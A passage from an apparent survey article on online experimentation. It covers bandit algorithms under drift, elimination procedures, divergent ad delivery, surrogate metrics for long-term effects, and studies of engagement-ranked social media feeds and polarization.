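4. The higher average attracted still more traffic, and after day 30 arm 1 got nearly all of it. The other arms were improving too, but too few people saw them for their averages to catch up.

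Arm 1 does not seem to have become the best arm after the second procedure dropped it, though in principle it could have. Towards the end of the experiment, the half without arm 1 earned more reward per user than the half that saw almost only arm 1.

In a second experiment, Thompson sampling sent most of its users to the arm that had the lowest estimated performance in the other half of the experiment, where users were split evenly among the arms. Midway through, this arm would have appeared significantly better than the others in a standard test on the Thompson sampling data. The two halves earned practically the same reward, so Thompson sampling brought little or no gain to offset the misleading result.

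The team ran dozens of these comparisons and highlighted the ones they found most interesting, so the examples don't show how often the method fails. In one comparison with only mild drift, Thompson sampling earned 2.45% more than the alternative, but its data didn't support a firm conclusion about any arm.

Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give a better idea of how often adaptive experiments mislead. In *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, they simulated bandits on 241 settings derived from 78 real experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS. They allowed ten updates with 100 users each and compared the quality of the arm each method chose at the end. A variant of Thompson sampling designed to find the best arm beat splitting users evenly among the arms in only 51.8% of the settings. When methods in this family did worse than the even split, the average shortfall was 10.7%. Che and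 colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting on early, temporary results. Their own method, which re-plans all the remaining batches after each update, beat the even split in 60.5% of the settings. The simulated tests had few users, and adaptive methods may do better in larger tests.

### Cumulative gain and elimination

The remedy that Fiez and colleagues propose begins by replacing the running average with a quantity that doesn't depend on when an arm got its traffic. The cumulative gain of arm $i$ is the reward it would have earned if everyone in the experiment had received it,

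$$G_{i,T}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t\,\mu_{i,t},$$

where $n_t$ is the total number of users on day $t$ and $\mu_{i,t}$ is the arm's true average reward that day. In the example B's cumulative gain is 1,100 + 600 = 1,700 purchases and A's is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500.

Nobody can show both versions to everyone, so the company has to estimate these totals. It divides the reward $r_{i,t}$ that the arm earned each day by the probability $p_{i,t}$ with which a user received that arm:

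$$\hat G_{i,T}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased because an arm with share $p_{i,t}$ earns $p_{i,t}\,n_t\,\mu_{i,t}$ on average, and dividing by $p_{i,t}$ leaves $n_t\,\mu_{i,t}$. For the data in the table, it gives 500/0.5 + 25/0.05 = 1,500 for A and 550/0.5 + 570/0.95 = 1,700 for B. The reversal disappears, and the company doesn't have to explain why sales fell, provided it assigned users at random and recorded the probabilities.

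The estimate is less precise, however, because each of A's 25 purchases on day 2 counts as 20, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. B's estimated lead of 200 purchases has a standard error of about 118, compared with 76 under an even split. Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits*, note that the variance grows with $1/p_{i,t}$, so an arm with a share of zero can't be estimated at all.

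The next step is to decide when a lead is large enough. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one look at a time fixed in advance, and a team that checks it every day will find a false winner more often than the stated error rate. An always-valid interval holds on all days at once. For the difference between two arms' cumulative gains, it extends by

$$C=\sqrt{(\hat V+\rho)\,\log\frac{\hat V+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^{2}}}$$

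on either side of the estimate. Here $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the difference, $\delta$ is the accepted error rate and $\rho$ is a positive constant that the company sets beforehand. With $\delta=0.1$ the interval extends at least 2.8 standard errors each way, whereas an ordinary 90% interval extends about 1.6. The company pays for the freedom to look every day with a wider interval.

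The full procedure combines these parts:

1. Each day, every remaining arm gets an equal share of users at random.
2. At the end of the day, the company estimates the cumulative gain of each remaining arm.
3. It drops any arm that trails another by more than the interval allows, after dividing $\delta$ by the number of arms to account for the many comparisons.
4. It repeats this until one arm is left.

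With two arms, the lead must be at least three standard errors before the procedure drops one. If the shop had used this procedure, B's lead after two days would have been 2.6 standard errors, so the shop would have kept both versions. If the next two days had brought the same traffic and results, the lead would have reached 3.7 standard errors, enough to drop A with a reasonable choice of $\rho$.

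Splitting traffic equally among the remaining versions keeps their assignment probabilities from becoming very small, and dropping weak versions limits the traffic wasted on them. In another of the live tests, the procedure dropped two very weak versions out of four after three days, and nearly 90% of all traffic in the test went to the two good ones. The company can therefore avoid a bandit without wasting traffic on hopeless versions for weeks.

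### What the remedies assume

The guarantee depends on the assumption that one arm's cumulative gain never falls behind that of any other arm, though the arm may lose on individual days. The procedure then keeps this arm with probability at least $1-\delta$. To be sure of finding it, the company must also assume that the arm's lead per user eventually stays above some fixed positive amount.

The Amazon team defends this with data from marketing experiments that split traffic evenly. The performance of all the messages varied a lot over time, but the gaps between them stayed relatively constant. That is plausible for messages, which people see briefly, but less so for a redesign that confuses regular customers in the first week and helps them afterwards. The procedure might drop such a redesign on day 5 and never try it again.

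More cautious methods never drop an arm. One of them, which Xiong and colleagues describe as the gold standard for unpredictable drift, ranks the arms and gives each a share of traffic proportional to one divided by its rank. With four arms, the shares are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. An arm that starts badly can therefore recover, but users receive bad arms for longer. In Amazon's simulation, this method lost nearly twice as much reward as elimination and took longer to find the best arm.

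Qin and Russo's "deconfounded" version of Thompson sampling uses a statistical model in which rewards depend on both the arm and a context, such as the day of the week or the user's country. Each arm's share of visitors is the probability that it has the best average over the whole population of contexts, for instance over a full week. The model can attribute a drop in sales on Tuesday to the day instead of to the arm that happened to have the most visitors. On Monday evening, the model's estimates still include uncertainty about the rest of the week, so the algorithm doesn't commit too early.

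In a simulated week with 100 users a day, deconfounded Thompson sampling, an even split and a form of sequential elimination all ended with a nearly optimal arm. Deconfounded Thompson sampling lost the least reward along the way. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which did not account for the day, often failed to identify which arm to choose.

Cumulative gain needs only the assignment probabilities, so it works when nobody knows what causes the drift. The model-based method can save more reward, but only if its model includes the real cause or describes well how rewards vary over time. A company with a strong, familiar weekly cycle therefore has good reason to use the model-based method. Elimination is safer for a company that expects unpredictable changes.

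Both methods also look backwards. They find the arm that was best on average during the experiment, and Qin and Russo acknowledge that this makes sense only if an arm that did well for a couple of weeks will probably continue to do well. A company that wants to know how much better the new version is today needs recent data on every arm. According to Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, this cost is unavoidable even when the same arm is always the best. Suppose there are $K$ arms, each arm's average drifts gradually by at most $L$ over the whole experiment, and the company wants intervals no wider than $w$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the extra lost reward is then of the order

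$$\frac{K}{w^{2}}\left(1+\frac{L}{w}\right).$$

Halving the width of the intervals quadruples this cost if there is no drift. When drift dominates, the cost becomes eight times as large, because old observations go out of date and the company has to keep replacing them.

### Two ads, two audiences

In the shop example, the company could undo the distortion because it knew the probabilities it had assigned. Advertisers who test ads on large platforms usually can't. The platform's A/B testing tool randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see, but a delivery algorithm then picks, from the users eligible for each ad, those it rates as the best match. The people who see ad A can therefore differ from those who see ad B, an effect known as divergent delivery.

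In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that Facebook showed different ads to different mixes of people in a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit, even though every ad had the same target audience. They tested 14 ads in 2018, which reached 96,150 people in three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer, which showed mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer, which showed a man in the foreground. These differences are modest, but gender is one of the few characteristics the platform reports. The algorithm also uses information that advertisers never see, so the audiences may have differed in other ways too.

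Their hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a result. An advertiser tests an ad full of words against an ad full of numbers on two types of user, "poets" and "quants". The effects in the table are the additional responses that each ad causes.

| | Effect on poets | Effect on quants | Quants among those who see it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
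| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad works better on both types of user, but the numbers ad gets the better overall result because the platform shows it mostly to quants, who respond more strongly to either ad. This is Simpson's paradox again, with types of user in place of days. If both ads had reached the same mix of users, with 57% quants, the words ad would have won by about 23 to 20. The advertiser can't reweight the results because it can't see the types or the probabilities.

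Researchers mostly from Meta, which owns Facebook, replied with far more data. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) compared the users reached by each ad in 181,890 A/B tests on up to 86 characteristics. In 22% of the comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Some of these differences arose because advertisers deliberately gave their ads different audiences or budgets. But when the settings were the same, the share was still 14.4% for ads meant to drive purchases or similar actions, and 5.1% for ads meant only to raise awareness.

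Burtch and colleagues argue that this is intentional and useful, since an A/B test tells advertisers how each campaign would perform in normal use, including the platform's targeting. They are right when an advertiser is choosing between two campaigns for the same platform. The result is misleading if the advertiser concludes that one message is more persuasive and puts it on posters, as Detroit's recruiters had hoped to do with their findings.

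Meta's other tool, the Lift test, compares people who may see an ad with a control group who would otherwise have been shown it. The groups were well balanced, with meaningful differences in only 0.16% of the comparisons. The test gives a sound estimate of what one ad achieves among its own audience, but it doesn't make two ads comparable, because each estimate refers to a different audience.

Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by using identical budgets and audiences, fixing where the ads appear, and asking the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to buy. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of these conditions, and those three showed no imbalance. The researchers found 17 more tests in two further years of data, and most characteristics in those tests showed no imbalance either.

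### Algorithms that learn from each other's users

Recommender systems add another difficulty because the arms can change during the test. A recommendation algorithm learns from what users click and watch. If a company tests a new algorithm on 5% of users, both algorithms may train on data that the old one largely produced. The test then measures how the new algorithm performs when it learns mostly from the old one's data.

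Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as the effect measured in the test minus the effect of a full launch. They expect it to favour the old algorithm in most cases. For example, a new algorithm might promote multiplayer games that are fun only when many people join, or a format that creators will adopt only once it reaches a large audience. These benefits can't appear while 95% of users are still on the old algorithm.

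Zheng and Zhao report that at Roblox, the gaming platform where they work, a new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in tests before two successive launches, but positive effects after both. Several changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in the tests. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes. They suggest that creators adapted their thumbnails and the algorithm then amplified the successful ones, which is plausible but untested.

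Shared data can also make the weaker algorithm look better. Suppose a greedy algorithm always recommends whichever of two games has the better record, while an exploring algorithm does the same for 90% of its recommendations and picks a game at random for the other 10%. Players like the better game 60% of the time and the other 50%. Once the exploring algorithm has learned which game is better, it satisfies 59.5% of its users. If the greedy algorithm ran alone and had a 30% chance of settling on the worse game, it would satisfy 57% on average. But in a test with shared data, it learns from the exploring algorithm's random recommendations and satisfies 60%, so it wins by 0.5 percentage points. After a full launch it would no longer have that data, and it would satisfy 2.5 points fewer users than the exploring algorithm.

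Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove for a broad class of algorithms that sharing data reverses the expected result of the test if the worse algorithm explores too little. If it explores too much, the test still picks the right winner. A company should therefore be suspicious when the apparent winner explores less, but it doesn't need to distrust every such comparison.

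Evidence suggests that data leak between groups in practice. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a test in which a large recommender system promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Consumption of recent content also rose in countries where the algorithm was unchanged, and more so where tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. This was a correlation across countries, so other links between them might explain part of it.

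Training each algorithm only on its own users' data can reduce the bias, but it gives both algorithms less data and puts the one with the smaller group at a disadvantage. Brennan and colleagues also considered assigning whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm. In their simulations, this removed less of the bias than separating the data and made the estimates less precise, but it didn't deprive either algorithm of data.

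A phased rollout is an easier check. If the apparent winner gets a larger share of users and the average result across all users gets worse, the apparent winner is probably the worse option. In the example, satisfaction would start to fall as the curious algorithm's share approached zero. However, the stages happen at different times, so a seasonal decline could look the same. Running different shares in comparable regions at the same time would help distinguish the two.

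## How often do short-term results in recommender systems point the wrong way?

Cumulative gain and elimination can show which version did best during an experiment, but a company usually wants the version that will do best over the following months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants did not regard sign reversals, in which a short-run gain becomes a long-run loss or the other way round, as a common problem.

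The finding covers the platforms' own long-run metrics, such as how many people open an app each day six months later, but not harm to users that never shows up in business metrics.

The experts also agreed on where reversals are more likely. The best-documented cases involve signals of content quality or relevance, which platforms use to rank misleading or worthless items lower. Another case is "hyper-monetization" in games, where players spend more at first and then leave, though the report cites no public example. The last is pricing, as on Airbnb, where a host can sell each night only once and guests book at different times in advance. If a new pricing rule raises prices for nights that are still months away, a short test records the early bookings lost but ends before later guests book at the higher price.

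This is the judgment of practitioners, and nobody has published a systematic count. The participants suspected that the public literature overstates reversals because they make better stories. But the evidence that reversals are rare is selective too. Long experiments take a lot of resources, so platforms tend to reserve them for important changes, and teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. As a result, platforms have much less long-run data on changes that looked bad at the start. Even a 1% reversal rate would mean at least 100 reversals a year on each large platform, because these platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

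*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), reports that Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other. But that statement concerns only two causes of reversal: regular users needing time to get used to a new design, and users clicking on something new out of curiosity. The same paper describes a fault in Microsoft's search engine Bing that raised revenue while making the product worse.

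Even when the sign stays the same, the size of an effect can change a lot. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of the final effect.

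### Predicting two months from two weeks

Instead of waiting, a company can use early behaviour to predict the long-run outcome. The most influential method is the surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The company takes users whose long-run outcome it already knows and fits a model that predicts this outcome from their early behaviour.
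2. It applies the model to the early behaviour of every user in the new experiment.
3. It compares the average prediction between the arms.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked a simple form of this at Netflix. They wanted to predict a member's average daily outcome over 63 days, $\mu_i$, from the same outcome on each of the first 14 days, $Y_{i1},\dots,Y_{i14}$:

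$$\hat\mu_i=\hat\beta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{14}\hat\beta_t\,Y_{it}.$$

They estimated the weights $\hat\beta_t$ either from the same members' behaviour before the test or from a similar test.

The model can give less weight to an early burst of interest. Suppose the weights are 0.3 on average viewing in the first week and 0.5 on average viewing in the second, and a new algorithm raises viewing by 4 minutes a day in the first week and 2 in the second. The predicted long-run gain is 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2 minutes a day, while a plain average of the two weeks gives 3.

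The Netflix data covered 1,098 arms from 200 A/B tests of personalization algorithms. An arm qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Decisions based on the 14-day predictions agreed with those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. But only 65% of the arms that qualified on the 63-day results also qualified on the predictions. Of the arms that qualified on the predictions, 79% also qualified on the 63-day results.

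These percentages are consistent if about one arm in ten qualified for launch at 63 days. Out of 1,000 arms, that would be 100. The predictions would identify 65 of them, miss 35 and select 17 others that the 63-day data did not support. The two sets of decisions would differ on 52 arms and agree on about 95%. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a company that launched nothing would agree with the 63-day decisions 90% of the time.

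More reassuringly, the predictions would not have launched any arm that was significantly harmful at 63 days. The published percentages suggest there were roughly 120 such arms, so a true error rate of 2% could still have produced no errors among them.

Several features of the study also make agreement more likely. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, and both figures come from the same members, so they share some chance errors. All the tests came from one product area. And a study that stops at 63 days can't detect a loss that takes a year to appear.

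Zhang and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for short tests. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks lets a company run up to four times as many. If the short tests find 65% of the good changes, the company needs only about 53% more tests to make the same gains. This assumes that extra tests require few resources and that the company has enough ideas of equal quality to test.

### What the prediction assumes

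The surrogate index gives the right answer only under strong assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the new version affects the long-run outcome only through the early behaviour that the model uses. In symbols,

$$Y \perp W \mid S,$$

where $W$ is the version a user received, $S$ is her early behaviour and $Y$ is her long-run outcome. Once the analyst knows $S$, learning $W$ must not change the forecast of $Y$.

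Suppose two people each make twelve searches in their first week. One has many questions, while the other keeps rephrasing the same few because the new version returns poor results. A model that uses only the number of searches predicts the same future for both. A permanent change also breaks the assumption in a more basic way, because it continues to affect users after the period the model covers.

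The second assumption, comparability, is that early behaviour predicts the long-run outcome the same way in the old data and the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that the two sets of data may differ greatly.

If the company trains the model on ordinary usage records instead of experiments, it must also assume that no other factor affects both early and late behaviour. The workshop participants doubted this, since people with a lot of free time may score high on both measures whichever version they get. In Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, a wide range of methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign.

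### Why a simple metric is hard to beat

A company can avoid much of this modelling by measuring the target itself over a shorter period. For example, a company that cares about daily users over six months can count daily users over one week. Sigerson and colleagues call this short-term measure an autosurrogate, and the participants broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on.

One reason is that the short-run figure may directly form part of the long-run one, as in the Netflix study. Another is that the alternatives need data few companies have. To learn the weights of ten early metrics from experiments alone, a company needs at least ten suitable long experiments, and in practice many more. Managers also want to know why a prediction moved, which is hard to explain with a complicated model. A better model could improve decisions at Netflix only slightly, because autosurrogates already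 agree closely with long-run results there.

But short tests can't usefully measure some targets. Nobody can count monthly users in a two-week test, and most people book travel too rarely for a short test to record many bookings. Early revenue is a poor guide to long-term results where a company can raise it at the expense of engagement. The participants also advised caution with new products and radical redesigns.

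Other targets hardly move. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains that subscription services can observe retention at the end of a test, but most product changes affect it too little for an everyday experiment to detect. With the settings he chose to make his simulations realistic, his formula gives about 20,000 users per group to detect an effect of typical size on the main business metric, compared with about 300 for a typical effect on the proxy. Chou, who works at Netflix, therefore proposes a weighted average of the two,

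$$\hat Z=a\hat P+(1-a)\hat Y,$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat Y$ are the measured effects on the proxy and the business metric. The best weight $a$ falls towards zero as the experiment grows, because a very large test no longer needs the proxy.

Companies can also wait until they have long-term results for some users. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes a streaming service that enrols users over twelve weeks and wants to know how many stay for 90 days. At a review after four months, it knows whether about a third of them stayed that long, and it has first-week engagement for everyone.

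### Reversals at Bing, YouTube and Facebook

The best-known reversals all concern the quality or relevance of what users see. The earliest was at Bing, where Microsoft deliberately gave some users search results from an older, inferior ranking algorithm between January and March 2011. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) analysed the experiment, which lasted 47 days and involved 2.2 million users.

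On the first day, the users with worse results made over 2% more distinct queries per session because they had to rephrase their searches. Sessions per user, a measure of how often people come back, also rose for the first three days. It then fell, but the loss in the running total did not become significant until almost two weeks into the experiment. Across all users, the average number of active days was 4.500 instead of 4.515, a small difference because many users never saw a seriously bad result. Among those who did, daily sessions fell by about 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% at the worst point.

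A different short-term metric, the share of successful searches, correctly fell as soon as the results got worse. A search counted as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds.

The Bing fault that Kohavi and colleagues described in 2012 had larger effects. It showed users very poor results, and distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people searched again and clicked on advertisements that now looked relatively useful. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches, so the fault seemed to advance two of the company's main goals. The researchers explained the contradiction by splitting the monthly number of queries into factors:

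$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people return, but more queries per session often means that people can't find what they want. Total queries are the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, so a rise in queries per session can hide a fall in sessions per user. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Kohavi and colleagues expected the fault to drive customers away over time, but they did not report a measured reversal in revenue.

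When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes these figures from an account by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow in a book, which it dates to 2017.

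Facebook ran the opposite test by removing quality signals for a random group of users. The most important signals were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them), according to an internal document from 2019. After two years, they were less active than other users, according to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for this difference.

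Facebook also sent some users only the most relevant notifications, in an experiment that lasted more than a year. Their time on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than the control group's. This is Meta's own account of a success, published by its analytics team in 2022. Sigerson and colleagues repeat it without giving numbers.

These cases prove that reversals happen, and they suggest a plausible explanation. Poor content can make people search, click or scroll more today and give them less reason to return. But companies and journalists chose these cases because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often reversals happen.

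### When teams or algorithms optimize the prediction

A proxy that worked in past experiments can fail once people design changes to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60 in past tests. A team that knows this could send everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications would raise engagement on day 7 but do little to make the product worth using on day 60.

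Suppose that in past tests, every 1% gain in engagement on day 7 came with a 0.5% gain on day 60, because the changes had made the product more useful. If the notification raises day-7 engagement by 4%, the model predicts a 2% gain on day 60. The true gain could be zero, or negative if people grow tired of the messages. This is causal Goodhart, and it breaks both assumptions of the surrogate index, because the notification changes how day-7 visits relate to day-60 engagement and the new experiment does not resemble the ones used to train the model.

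A bandit that chooses when to send notifications, with day-7 engagement as its reward, would settle on the seventh day without anyone intending it, because that schedule produces the highest reward. Participants generally thought that a surrogate works only among experiments of the same kind, so a surrogate learned from notification tests could mislead in a test of a ranking algorithm. Even within one kind of experiment, a surrogate can become outdated as teams change what they try.

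Checking a surrogate therefore requires new long experiments from time to time. The participants thought even a few were worth running, and the most useful ones would test changes that looked good on the surrogate.

### What a bandit would have done

Suppose a bandit had controlled each of these changes, using the misleading early metric as its reward and updating every hour or day.

In Facebook's test, Thompson sampling would probably have removed the quality signals for almost everyone. If the 0.4% gain in impressions was already there on the first day, and the standard deviation of impressions per user was about equal to the mean, then with 5 million users on each version the gain would have been more than six standard errors. Thompson sampling would then have moved practically all traffic to the worse feed by day 2, and hourly updates could have done so sooner.

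At YouTube and in Facebook's notification experiment, a bandit would have made the opposite mistake. If watch time fell in the first days, the bandit would have put nearly everyone back on the ranking that favoured tabloid-style videos. Too few people would then have remained on the better ranking for YouTube to see watch time recover at three months. A bandit would also have led Facebook to abandon its notification filter long before the first anniversary.

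How a bandit would have behaved at Bing depends on its reward. A bandit that maximized queries per session would have sent nearly all traffic to the faulty version on day 2, since the difference was more than five standard errors on the first day. One that maximized revenue would presumably have favoured the faulty version too. With sessions per user as the reward, the bandit would have sent somewhat more traffic to the faulty version for a few days, without strong evidence either way. But a bandit that maximized successful searches would have quickly moved users away from the faulty version, so fewer people would have been given worse results than in the 47-day experiment.

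A bandit could in principle correct itself once long-run losses appeared, but only if it kept crediting each user's later behaviour to the version she first received. Many bandits record one quick reward per choice and never revise it. Moving users between versions makes the problem worse, because bad experiences have lasting effects. Kohavi and colleagues found that users exposed to one serious bug had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour three months later. If a bandit moves such a user to the good version, it will count her low activity against that version.

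The rarity of sign reversals is also less reassuring for a bandit with many arms, because the experts compared a new version with the old one, and a bandit compares new versions with each other. Suppose one arm has the effect of Pinterest's badges, raising daily users by 7% at first and 2.5% later, while another raises them by a steady 4%. Neither effect reverses, but the bandit picks the first arm and gets the smaller long-run gain. Participants said that such fading effects are common. One platform ignores the first few days of every test for this reason, but a bandit that updates hourly may have chosen an arm by then.

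In most of these cases, an ordinary A/B test would have helped only if the company had waited long enough before launching the apparent winner. A bandit might do better if its reward were based on predicted long-run behaviour, but those predictions would have the weaknesses described above.

Long experiments are also harder to interpret when the product includes a bandit. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, a contextual bandit keeps changing as it learns from new data, even if no engineer modifies it. After a year, the company has measured the combined effect of many versions, and the one running at the end may be only a few days old.

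## Does optimizing engagement serve the people who use a recommender system?

The reversals at Bing, YouTube and Facebook concerned the platforms' own metrics. A feed could raise those metrics for years and still be bad for the people who read it.

Most of the evidence on this question concerns feeds that rank posts by the engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time) that a model predicts for each one. Companies usually choose the ranking formula through A/B tests and launch decisions. Few studies isolate the effect of a bandit shifting traffic, so the evidence is relevant to bandits mainly because they often use the same rewards. The 2010 Yahoo news bandit, for example, used only clicks as its reward.

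Later ranking systems use more than clicks. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would reply or spend at least two minutes on it. These predictions describe behaviour more fully, but they still don't include whether the user was glad to have seen the tweet.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all of these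 tweets, in random order.

The chronological feed already reflects whom people choose to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both feeds will contain angry posts, so only the difference between the feeds measures what the ranking adds. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive number means the ranked feed has more of the quality.

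| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about her own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

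The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and all of these results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the ranked feed, which were all four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, since people presumably return to a product that makes them feel good.

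The last row is the most relevant here. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the algorithm picked, so engagement ranking does take some account of what people want. But they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen without it. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that looked only at time spent, or only at average satisfaction, would have missed the problem with political tweets.

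Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore reinforce agreement with their own side.

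When several tweets had the same score, the researchers gave preference to those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This small change produced a feed with much less hostile content and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. Both feeds were exploratory and drew on only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that users would be happy to read.

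The audit has other limits. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. People may also say they want what they think they ought to want. The study covered a single moment for each user, so it can't show whether a reader who felt worse about the other side after one tweet still felt that way a month later.

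### Longer experiments on real feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw on X for a week. A browser extension sent each post to a language model, which checked it for eight attitudes such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. For some users, the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. For others, it added such posts. The researchers measured affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters, with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

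Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer of these posts ended about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more ended about 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The change in the feed also altered how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling during the week. This supports the audit by showing that the kind of content Twitter's ranking amplified can affect attitudes for at least several days.

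Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their study was small for measuring such an effect. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That is more than a third lower, but we can't tell from the data whether the difference was due to chance.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the whole algorithm instead of one kind of post. In the summer of 2023 they paid X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological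 one had no significant effect on their political views.

Neither switch changed affective polarization. This qualifies the audit, because more hostile tweets did not leave people measurably more hostile after seven weeks. The result is compatible with that of Piccardi and colleagues, who changed only the most hostile posts and recruited people with a lot of politics in their feeds. By contrast, switching the whole algorithm changes many things at once. On X, it made posts from entertainment accounts 21% more common and posts from news organizations 58% less common.

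The longest and broadest of these experiments tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to the platforms' normal feeds. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

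On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X had already maximized the time people spent on it, outside researchers with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. So at least on X, a feed can be made less divisive without reducing the time people spend there.

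However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of the ranking that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The news ranking also reduced polarization the most, so a feed that is better for society may be less pleasant to read.

The drop in polarization is also the least certain of the three main findings. The team tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if nothing has an effect. The results for time on X and user experience passed a stricter 1% threshold. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes the drop in polarization more credible. The measured drop may also understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their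 phones.

### What happens without personalization

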